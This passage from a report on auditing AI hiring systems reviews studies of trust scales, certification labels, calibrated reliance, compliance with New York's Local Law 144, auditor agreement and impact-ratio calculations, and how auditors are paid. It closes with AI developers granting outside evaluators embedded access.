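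*Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively* (2024) presents a newer scale that divides trust differently. Respondents mark a point between two opposite words for each item. The researchers grouped the items based on the responses, cut them from 33 to 27, and found two factors. Eighteen items measure cognitive trust, which rests on judgements about the AI, and nine measure affective trust, which rests on feelings towards it. The alphas were 0.98 and 0.96, high enough to suggest that some items measure nearly the same thing. Scores on this scale cannot be converted into scores on the older one, so an auditor comparing two products has to use the same scale for both.

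Neither alpha nor factor analysis shows whether people act on their answers. Researchers can study this by recording how often people change a decision after seeing an AI's advice. In the video experiment, trust scores correlated strongly (0.85) with those from another trust questionnaire, but participants never had to rely on the car or the chatbot. For the hiring system, an auditor could compare recruiters' trust scores with how often they depart from its ranking.

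### A survey of 47 countries

In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people online between November 2024 and January 2025. Researchers at the University of Melbourne ran this survey, the fourth in a series conducted with the accounting firm KPMG. Each country had at least 1,001 respondents, and most national samples matched the adult population by age, gender and region. Because the survey was online and half the respondents had been to university, it probably underrepresents people with no internet access or little schooling.

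Among respondents, 66% used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it, meaning to rely on its output or share information with it. The share willing to trust it was 52% for AI in healthcare and 42% for AI in human resources, which includes hiring. Willingness to trust AI ranged from 25% in Finland to 79% in Nigeria. More respondents thought AI systems technically able (65%) than thought them safe and ethical (52%).

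In 17 countries, the researchers could compare the answers with those from late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT.

| Share of respondents in 17 countries | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| See AI systems as trustworthy | 63% | 56% |
| Are willing to rely on AI systems | 52% | 43% |
| Are worried about AI | 49% | 62% |
| Use AI at work (employees only) | 54% | 67% |

Use of AI rose while trust in it fell, so the number of people who use a system is poor evidence that they trust it. Half of the employees surveyed feared being left behind if they did not use AI, and job applicants have even less choice.

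The survey also asked what would make people more willing to trust an AI system. The most popular of eight safeguards was the right to keep one's data out of the system (86%). Accuracy monitoring and the possibility of human correction each got 84%, and clear accountability got 82%. Assurance by an independent third party came last, at 74%. KPMG, which helped fund the survey, sells such assurance, so its commercial interest is unlikely to explain the low ranking. Perhaps many people did not know what such assurance involves.

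These answers are weak evidence of what would change anyone's mind. Respondents could approve of every safeguard without giving anything up or choosing between them, and large majorities approved of all eight. Some other answers cannot rest on much knowledge. Although 83% of respondents knew of no law or policy on AI in their country, 43% considered the existing rules and safeguards adequate.

The survey is even less useful for detecting discrimination. About 31% of respondents said they had experienced or observed bias or unfair treatment from AI, and 54% said they had experienced or observed increased fairness. Neither figure shows how often AI treats people unfairly, because an applicant who is rejected seldom knows how the system treated anyone else.

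### Do certification labels raise trust?

Experiments can show whether seeing a safeguard changes people's answers. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) tested the Digital Trust Label, a Swiss label that companies get after an audit against 35 criteria. In a survey, 302 people in Switzerland read about AI systems for high-stakes uses, such as hiring, and low-stakes ones, such as recommending music. They chose one of each and rated their trust in both from 0 to 100. They then learned about the label and rated the same two systems again, this time with the label.

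Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for the high-stakes systems and from 67 to 73 for the low-stakes ones. However, no comparison group gave two ratings without seeing a label. People who have just read about a label can guess what the researchers expect, so some of the increase may come from the study's design.

de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, avoided this problem by randomly choosing who saw a label. In their first two experiments, with 128 and 232 people, everyone read the same description of MyJob, a fictional AI system that decides which applicants get an interview. Some also saw a label for trustworthy AI with a short explanation. In the first experiment, the label raised cognitive trust by 0.95 points on a seven-point scale. In the second, a simple label raised it by 2.06 points, and one that also listed the EU's seven requirements raised it by 2.63.

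The list gave no test results, error rates or selection rates, so participants who saw it learned nothing more about how MyJob treats applicants. They still trusted MyJob more than participants who saw the simple label did.

Most participants in those two experiments were young and lived in Germany. The third experiment had 846 participants, chosen to resemble the British population, and the fuller label raised cognitive trust by about 0.8 points. This is probably the best estimate of the three, but it may be too high because the comparison group read that their system had not received a label, which could have lowered their trust. The effect was about the same for high-stakes and low-stakes uses, unlike in the Swiss survey.

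The label also lowered trust in unlabelled systems. People who had first rated a labelled system gave a second, unlabelled one 3.92 for cognitive trust, compared with 4.21 from people who had seen no label. A small provider that cannot afford an audit could therefore lose trust even if its product is as good as its competitor's.

Other studies suggest that a label's effect depends on who issues it. Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust?*, found that seals generally did not change people's trust in an AI system but increased it among those who trusted the issuer. This may help to explain why de Almeida and colleagues found larger effects, since they had described their issuer as a specialised foundation with a panel of experts. In interviews about AI labels, Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Communication Gap*, found that credibility strongly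 influenced trust, although interviewees disagreed about whether companies could certify themselves. Labels can also increase mistrust. In an experiment on website seals with 757 people, *Why So Skeptical?* found that scepticism about seals made people mistrust the provider more.

Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, asked 100 people to judge fictional smart fridges and voice assistants, some with a traffic-light label. People trusted products with higher-level labels more and thought they were worth more money. But they judged unlabelled products about the same as those with a middle-level label. If an A to G label for hiring systems were voluntary, a provider that expected an F would therefore do better to go without one. A law that made every provider display its grade would remove that advantage.

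### Do labels help the systems that deserve trust?

The experiments with the Swiss label, MyJob and the invented fridges show that labels can raise trust, but not that they raise it more for better systems, because the systems' real quality never varied. Whether labels do this depends on how well the auditors tell good systems from bad ones. Suppose there are 100 hiring systems, of which 50 treat applicants fairly and 50 do not, and two possible audits.

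| | Strict audit | Lax audit |
|---|---|---|
| Fair systems that get the label | 45 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Unfair systems that get the label | 5 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Share of labelled systems that are fair | 45/50 = 90% | 40/70 ≈ 57% |

Applicants see the same label in both cases and would presumably trust it equally. Most of that trust is deserved after the strict audit, but after the lax one the label is only slightly better than a coin toss.

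In *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, Liao and Sundar (2022) use the term "trustworthiness cue" for anything people use to judge a system, including a label. They warn that companies can manipulate cues to earn undeserved trust, and recommend "expensive" cues, whose cost makes deception harder. An outside test of the ranking is expensive in this sense, unlike a sentence about fairness on the provider's website. However, people often judge by cheap cues. In a survey of 2,500 people that Liao and Sundar cite, participants judging websites mentioned the look of the design most often.

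The provider of the hiring system could therefore raise its survey scores by hiring a designer or adding a badge, while the system still ranked applicants lower for career breaks. Because scores can rise without any change to the ranking, auditors cannot certify a system on the basis of a survey.

### Calibrated trust

People who use a system every day may learn how good it is, so their trust, at least, may be informative. Researchers call trust calibrated when people rely on a system's correct outputs but not its wrong ones. Measuring this requires cases with known answers. For example, two recruiters could each review the system's advice on 100 test CVs, where the advice is right for 80 and wrong for 20.

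| | Follows correct advice | Follows wrong advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First recruiter | 72 of 80 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 0 points |
| Second recruiter | 72 of 80 (90%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 70 points |

The first recruiter follows the advice more often than the second and would probably score higher on a trust questionnaire. But she follows bad advice as readily as good, so her trust doesn't protect applicants. The second recruiter's reliance is much better calibrated to the quality of the advice.

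Liao and Sundar describe two further aspects of appropriate trust. Resolution means that trust changes when the system's quality changes, for example after an update. Specificity means that people distinguish between a system's functions. For example, a recruiter might rely on a system to check for a forklift licence but not to judge a career break.

In the video experiment, people's trust followed the AI's performance. Whether the AI had worked or failed accounted for 45% of the variation in trust ratings. But the failures were obvious, since anyone can see that the sky is not brown. People can't tell just by looking at a ranking of job applicants whether the person in 200th place belongs there.

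The European Commission's experiment on hiring and lending measured reliance directly and found that professionals followed the biased AI as often as the fair one. The experiment compared two AI systems rather than right and wrong advice from one, so it does not fully test calibration. Still, it suggests that people may not rely less on an AI system with a fault like discrimination, which cannot be seen in any single recommendation.

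An auditor can test calibration by including both correct recommendations and planted errors in the trial and comparing how often the recruiter follows each. The correct recommendations are needed because a recruiter who rejects all the planted errors may be rejecting everything.

### When people's perceptions are the right evidence

Some criteria concern what people understand or experience, and for these their answers are proper evidence. If the criterion is that applicants understand why the system rejected them, the auditor has to ask them, because even a technically accurate explanation fails if nobody can follow it. Labels also need to be understood. In interviews for the Swiss label study, 11 of 12 people said "security" covered what they had in mind, but only 2 of 12 said this of "fair user interaction".

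Testing people's understanding works better than asking them whether they understand. Three in five respondents to the 47-country survey said they could use AI effectively, yet nearly half did not know that social media platforms use it. The auditor could give applicants the explanation of their result and ask which change to their CV would have altered it. If most choose wrongly, the provider has to rewrite the explanation, even if the applicants said it was clear.

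To assess perceived fairness, the auditor can ask applicants whether they had a chance to explain a career break, whether they got a reason for the decision, and whether the procedure felt fair. The employer's files may show that it sent every applicant a letter, but not whether any of them felt that someone had considered their case.

Survey results depend on whom an auditor asks, because people who get what they want are more likely to call a procedure fair. Suppose an employer invites 20 of 400 applicants to interview, and 18 of those 20 say the procedure was fair, as do 114 of the 380 rejected applicants. The employer could survey only the people it invited and report 90%, although the figure for all applicants is 33%. To find out whether a new rejection letter helps, the auditor should compare rejected applicants who got the new letter with rejected applicants who got the old one.

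Persuasion can affect these answers too. A kind letter may make applicants feel fairly treated even if the ranking marks women down. Their answers would count towards the criterion that applicants feel heard, but the auditor would still need selection rates and paired tests to check for equal treatment. Complaints are often more useful to her than praise. If many rejected applicants say that nobody considered their career breaks, she can test CVs with career breaks next.

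## Studies of audits themselves: compliance, agreement and effect

When a law requires employers to commission audits of their hiring systems, someone still has to check whether employers comply, whether a second auditor would report the same result, and whether applicants fare better afterwards. New York City is a useful place to study these questions because Local Law 144 requires employers to post their bias audits online, where researchers can look for them.

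### Looking for audits as a job seeker would

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, trained 155 students at Cornell University to look for these audits. In the autumn of 2023 the students searched the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed profiles of 391 employers, for up to 30 minutes each. They also looked for the notice that employers must give applicants about the tool. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask whether they had missed anything.

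| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without openings there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. Students who failed to find an audit had clicked through 19 pages on average. One employer posted an audit with a disclaimer that, in its opinion, the law did not cover its tool. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent employers who recruit warehouse staff.

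The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such a tool, and others may have decided that the law does not cover theirs, since employers judge for themselves how much weight their recruiters give the ranking. Others may never have heard of the law, still be looking for an auditor, have hidden the audit on a hard-to-find page of their website, have sent the notice by email, or have an audit that they decided not to post. Only some of these are breaches, and an outsider cannot tell which explanation applies to which employer. Wright and colleagues call this ambiguity "null compliance". They cannot calculate a compliance rate because nobody knows how many employers should have posted an audit.

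Of the 26 employers that answered the emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said that, to comply, it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. A search for audits would not have detected this change.

### Why the published results look good

Wright and colleagues found audits that reported 386 impact ratios, only nine of which were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. But in interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many, and perhaps most, of the tools on the market have ratios below that threshold. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a tool that the law covered and then did not post the audit.

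Those clients had a motive for not posting their audits, because a low ratio could help a rejected applicant to sue. Wright and colleagues put the maximum penalty for not posting at $547,500 a year, and losing a discrimination case can cost a large employer much more. One employer took down an audit that showed ratios below 0.8 in two categories and did not reply when the researchers asked about it, though it may have stopped using the tool. The published audits are probably more favourable than the unpublished ones, but we cannot tell from these data by how much.

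Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, found less reassuring results in a larger collection of 116 audits from 44 reports, which was every audit they could find up to early November 2024. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier count because an audit contains many ratios, and a single low one is enough to put it in the 53%. All the low ratios were for racial groups or for combinations of race and sex. None came from comparing women with men overall, so an auditor who checked only sex would have missed them.

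### Enforcement in New York

The city relied on complaints to enforce the law, but applicants can hardly complain about a tool they do not know exists. The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the system ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. The department received only two complaints in the period, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026).

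The complaints procedure also covers very little. The department's page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, says that people can report an employer that had no audit, posted no summary or gave no notice, but it does not list a low impact ratio as grounds for a complaint.

By mid-2025 Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law. The department has since accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. Its new commissioner, Samuel Levine, has an AI strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). In November the law firm WilmerHale warned its clients about the department's bigger budget, larger staff and new research division in *Don’t Try This in New York City*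 (2026), and advised companies to list their automated hiring tools.

The city has also ordered a study of how such tools affect employees, in New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026). Employers now have more reason to expect an investigation, but nobody has repeated the students' search to see whether more employers are posting audits.

### Audits of large platforms in the EU

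The EU's Digital Services Act avoids New York's counting problem because the European Commission publishes a list of the platforms that need a yearly outside audit. A platform on the list cannot quietly decide that the duty does not apply to it. Platforms began publishing the audit reports in late 2024, along with their responses to the auditors' recommendations, so researchers can check whether a platform did what it promised and whether auditors repeat the same criticism in the next report.

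A platform may remove confidential information from an audit report before publishing it, so outsiders may see the auditor's opinion without the evidence behind it. In *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024), Terzis, Veale and Gaumann warned that traditional audit firms would bring standard procedures, tight deadlines and layers of subcontractors, which would crowd out the more ambitious methods that researchers had developed. They wrote before the first reports appeared, so they based their argument on the law and the audit industry, and the reports could still prove them wrong.

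The reports are a poor test of whether auditors agree, because different firms usually examine different platforms. If a platform changes auditor and gets a better opinion, it may have improved or the new firm may be more lenient. Two firms would have to audit the same platform in the same year to settle this.

### Do auditors agree?

In New York, the department checked the audits that 32 companies had posted and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same audits and found at least 17 possible problems.

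DLA Piper does not give a figure for agreement, but a rough one is easy to calculate. Suppose the 17 problems concern 17 different companies, including the one that the department criticised. The two reviewers then agreed on 16 of the 32 companies, one that both faulted and 15 that both cleared. Because the department cleared almost everyone, chance alone would produce agreement on about 47%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, is:

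κ = (0.50 − 0.47) / (1 − 0.47) ≈ 0.06

That agreement is hardly better than chance, though it was somewhat higher if some companies had several problems each. The Comptroller also found that the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help, so the low agreement may be due more to a careless review than to unclear criteria.

Careful auditors can also disagree about how to calculate an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. No ratio should exceed 1, but Gerchick and colleagues found at least one that did in 54% of the audits, mostly because auditors differed on which groups could serve as the comparison. The rules let an auditor leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and a small group can easily have the highest rate.

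Suppose the hiring system selects 120 of 300 white applicants (40%), 66 of 194 Black applicants (34%) and 3 of 6 Native Hawaiian applicants (50%).

| How the auditor treats the smallest group | Ratio for Black applicants | Ratio for Native Hawaiian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves it out altogether | 0.34 / 0.40 = 0.85 | Not reported |
| Uses it as the comparison group | 0.34 / 0.50 = 0.68 | 1.00 |
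| Reports it but compares everyone with white applicants | 0.34 / 0.40 = 0.85 | 0.50 / 0.40 = 1.25 |

Both auditors worked from the same 500 applications, but only the second auditor's report contains a ratio below 0.8. That ratio depends on just six Native Hawaiian applicants. The small number is a good reason to leave them out, but a report that does so contains nothing about how the system treats Native Hawaiians.

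Auditors make other choices before they reach this calculation. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city's rules let each auditor decide how to access the tool, which evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor may leave out data from certain periods if the report discloses this. For example, if the provider retrained the hiring system in March, one auditor might use data from the whole year and another only data from the months since.

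Agreement tends to be better when the questions are narrow and the evidence is public. For the first Foundation Model Transparency Index, in 2023, researchers from Stanford and other universities scored ten AI developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclosed. Two scorers initially agreed on 85.2% of the 1,000 answers. Since the developers averaged 37 points out of 100, chance agreement would have been about 53%, which implies a kappa of nearly 0.7. That is respectable for research but below the 0.80 that Caban proposes, on a similar statistic, for scores that decide legal compliance. The scorers were also members of the team that wrote the questions.

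Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, wrote a rubric that grades both how an organisation built a system and how well the system turned out, on four levels from "lagging" to "industry-leading". They tried it on a company's document-tagging tool and on a public agency's system for allocating housing assistance. Members of the team carried out both trials, so these results, too, cannot show whether an outside assessor would choose the same grades.

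Low agreement between auditors makes certificates easy to exploit. Suppose the hiring system is a borderline case that half of all auditors would pass. If the provider hires three auditors separately and publishes only a favourable report, it has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.5³) of getting at least one. A certification scheme could limit this by making providers register each audit before it starts. It could also have two assessors independently grade the same sample of files, and it could publish how often they agree to show employers how much a certificate depends on who issued it.

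### Do audits change anything?

*Gender Shades* (Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, 2018) audited three companies' software for guessing a person's sex from a photograph and found that it made by far the most mistakes with darker-skinned women. *Actionable Auditing* (Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) tested the companies' new versions on the same photographs and added two companies that the first audit had not covered. Its results include error rates for darker-skinned women.

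| Company | First audit | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

If general technical progress explained the improvement, Amazon and Kairos should have improved too. The comparison is strong but not conclusive evidence that the first audit contributed, because the researchers did not choose the companies at random. The three companies also knew which photographs the auditors had used and could have tuned their software to them, so the software may have improved less for other people.

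Outside researchers had similar success with the health algorithm that used cost as a stand-in for need, and Twitter stopped most of its automatic photo cropping after its users exposed a bias. In each of these cases, somebody published a specific fault that the company could reproduce. Publication does not always lead to a change, however. Northpointe rejected ProPublica's conclusion about COMPAS, and a company has little reason to change a product if it disputes the critics' definition of fairness.

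It is harder to tell whether the compulsory audits in New York have improved any hiring tool. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some successors seemed to use data from the same period as the earlier report. Employers often replaced the old report at the same web address. The reports also gave no version numbers to show whether the tool had changed. A rise in a ratio from 0.75 to 0.85 could result from a better tool, different applicants or a different choice of data.

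Kim and colleagues say that properly testing whether their own method works would require a randomised study over several years, which they have not attempted. For hiring systems, researchers could recruit a hundred employers, audit a random half immediately and the rest two years later, and compare the two groups' selection rates before the second round of audits. Few tools for responsible AI have been tested this way. Kim and colleagues cite a review by Kuehnert and others that found not even suggestive evidence of usability or effectiveness for about two-thirds of them.

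### What auditors say about standards and access

In *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini surveyed 152 people who worked on algorithm audits or related subjects and interviewed ten leaders in the field. Kim and colleagues summarized the available standards as minimal at best. Ojewale and colleagues later interviewed 35 audit practitioners and reviewed hundreds of tools. They found many tools for evaluating a system but far less support for the steps before and after, such as discovering harms or getting a company to act on the results.

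The situation with standards has improved a little. Kim and colleagues cite a more recent study by Schiff and others, which found that auditing practice was converging on the EU AI Act and NIST's risk management framework, though both remain broad.

New York's Local Law 144 places its duties on employers, most of whom rent their tools from a vendor. An employer can hire an auditor, but usually neither can see the vendor's training data or the tool's inner workings. Auditors interviewed about the law described trouble getting the data they needed. Some also worried that its loose rules would let dishonest auditors pick convenient figures.

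Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, also identify problems with the data that audits require, how reliable those data are and which groups the law covers. They work for Eticas, a firm that sells broader audits, and would gain if cities asked for more. But Gerchick and colleagues, from universities and a civil liberties group, reached similar conclusions.

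The lowest of Kim and colleagues' four overall verdicts is that the assessor did not have enough access to evaluate the system. An auditor who could use that verdict would not have to choose between refusing a job and certifying a system she had barely seen. Their rubric treats affected communities as a group to interview, but their trials left this group out. The eleven people they spoke to about the two systems were leaders, designers, developers, deployers and users.

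### Who pays the auditor

An auditor has a reason to be lenient if her client can replace her. The clearest evidence on how much this matters comes from outside AI. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants had chosen and paid their own pollution auditors. Those auditors tended to report emissions just under the legal limit when the true emissions were above it.

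For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. Later they also paid auditors more for accuracy. Auditors in this group were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment.

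A city could adopt the same arrangement for hiring tools by collecting a fee from employers and assigning auditors at random. Repeating the measurements would be harder than for a smokestack, which has one true emission rate at a given moment, because two auditors of a hiring system would first have to agree on a definition of fairness. Random assignment would still prevent an employer from choosing the auditor with the most convenient definition.

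### Credibility for systems that nobody has examined

Critics say that audits are sometimes useless and, more seriously, that a weak audit makes a bad system look safe. Gerchick and colleagues found several examples. Some audits used invented applicants, which the law allows when real data are scarce, and generated their scores at random. Random scores will usually appear to treat every group fairly, whatever the tool does. Another audit that relied on test data displayed all its results on a dashboard in green, marked "clear".

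One auditor gave tools a "pass" although it did not know the race or sex of the vast majority of the applicants. Missing information of this kind can change a result completely. Suppose the hiring system selects 36 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men, for an impact ratio of 0.90, but another 50 applicants did not state their sex. To find the limits, Gerchick and colleagues assume that all the missing people belong to one group:

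lowest possible rate for women = 36 / (100 + 50) = 24%

highest possible rate for women = (36 + 50) / (100 + 50) ≈ 57%

With the men's rate at 40%, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.60 to 1.43. Of the published ratios for which they could do this calculation, 70% might really have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the share fell to 28%, which is still far too high to declare that the ratios pass overall.

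A reader may also misunderstand whose data an audit contains. Reports that JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies posted about tools from the vendor HireVue seemed to include results from the same analysis. This may be legitimate, since the law lets employers pool their data, but an applicant to one company could easily think the figures describe how that company treats people like her.

The experiments with certification labels suggest that such claims are persuasive, since people trusted a hiring system more when they saw a label without any test results. Gerchick and colleagues could expose the random scores and missing data only because employers had to publish something, which is a reason to keep the audits. Better rules would still require publication but ban the word "pass" unless the report gives the standard, the version of the tool and the number of people missing from the data.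 Gerchick and colleagues also want a central public archive that keeps old reports, which would have saved them hundreds of hours of searching.

### Accreditation and closer access

Governments and standards bodies have concentrated on the quality of auditors. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the British market for AI assurance, which includes auditing, and valued the market at about £1.01 billion. Independent firms made up a relatively small part of the market. The government planned a voluntary code of ethics for auditors, a description of the skills they need, and guidance on the information companies should give them. Because the code would be voluntary, it could not require providers to share their test records, though it could help auditors explain why they need them.

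ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published in July 2025, sets requirements for organisations that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI. The requirements cover matters such as auditors' competence, and a national accreditation body can use them to check certifiers. This should make certificates more consistent. But the certificates concern how a company manages its AI, so an accredited certifier could correctly approve the provider's procedures without testing how the hiring system treats career breaks.

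Two AI developers have given outside evaluators greater access, for a different kind of audit. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given access similar to an employee's to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* that it cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a defined scope. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the four publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

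Unlike an auditor who gets only a finished report, an evaluator inside the company can read unreleased test results and question the staff who produced them. But the developer still chooses whom to admit and must agree to what they examine. Redactions can protect trade secrets and security, but they can also hide the details readers most need. A three-month delay in publishing a report might be harmless if the model is still in the laboratory. If the report concerned a hiring system already in use, the employer would keep rejecting people based on a ranking that the provider and the auditor both knew was faulty. An auditor negotiating access to such a system should therefore get a fixed limit on any delay and the right to state in the report how much the provider removed.
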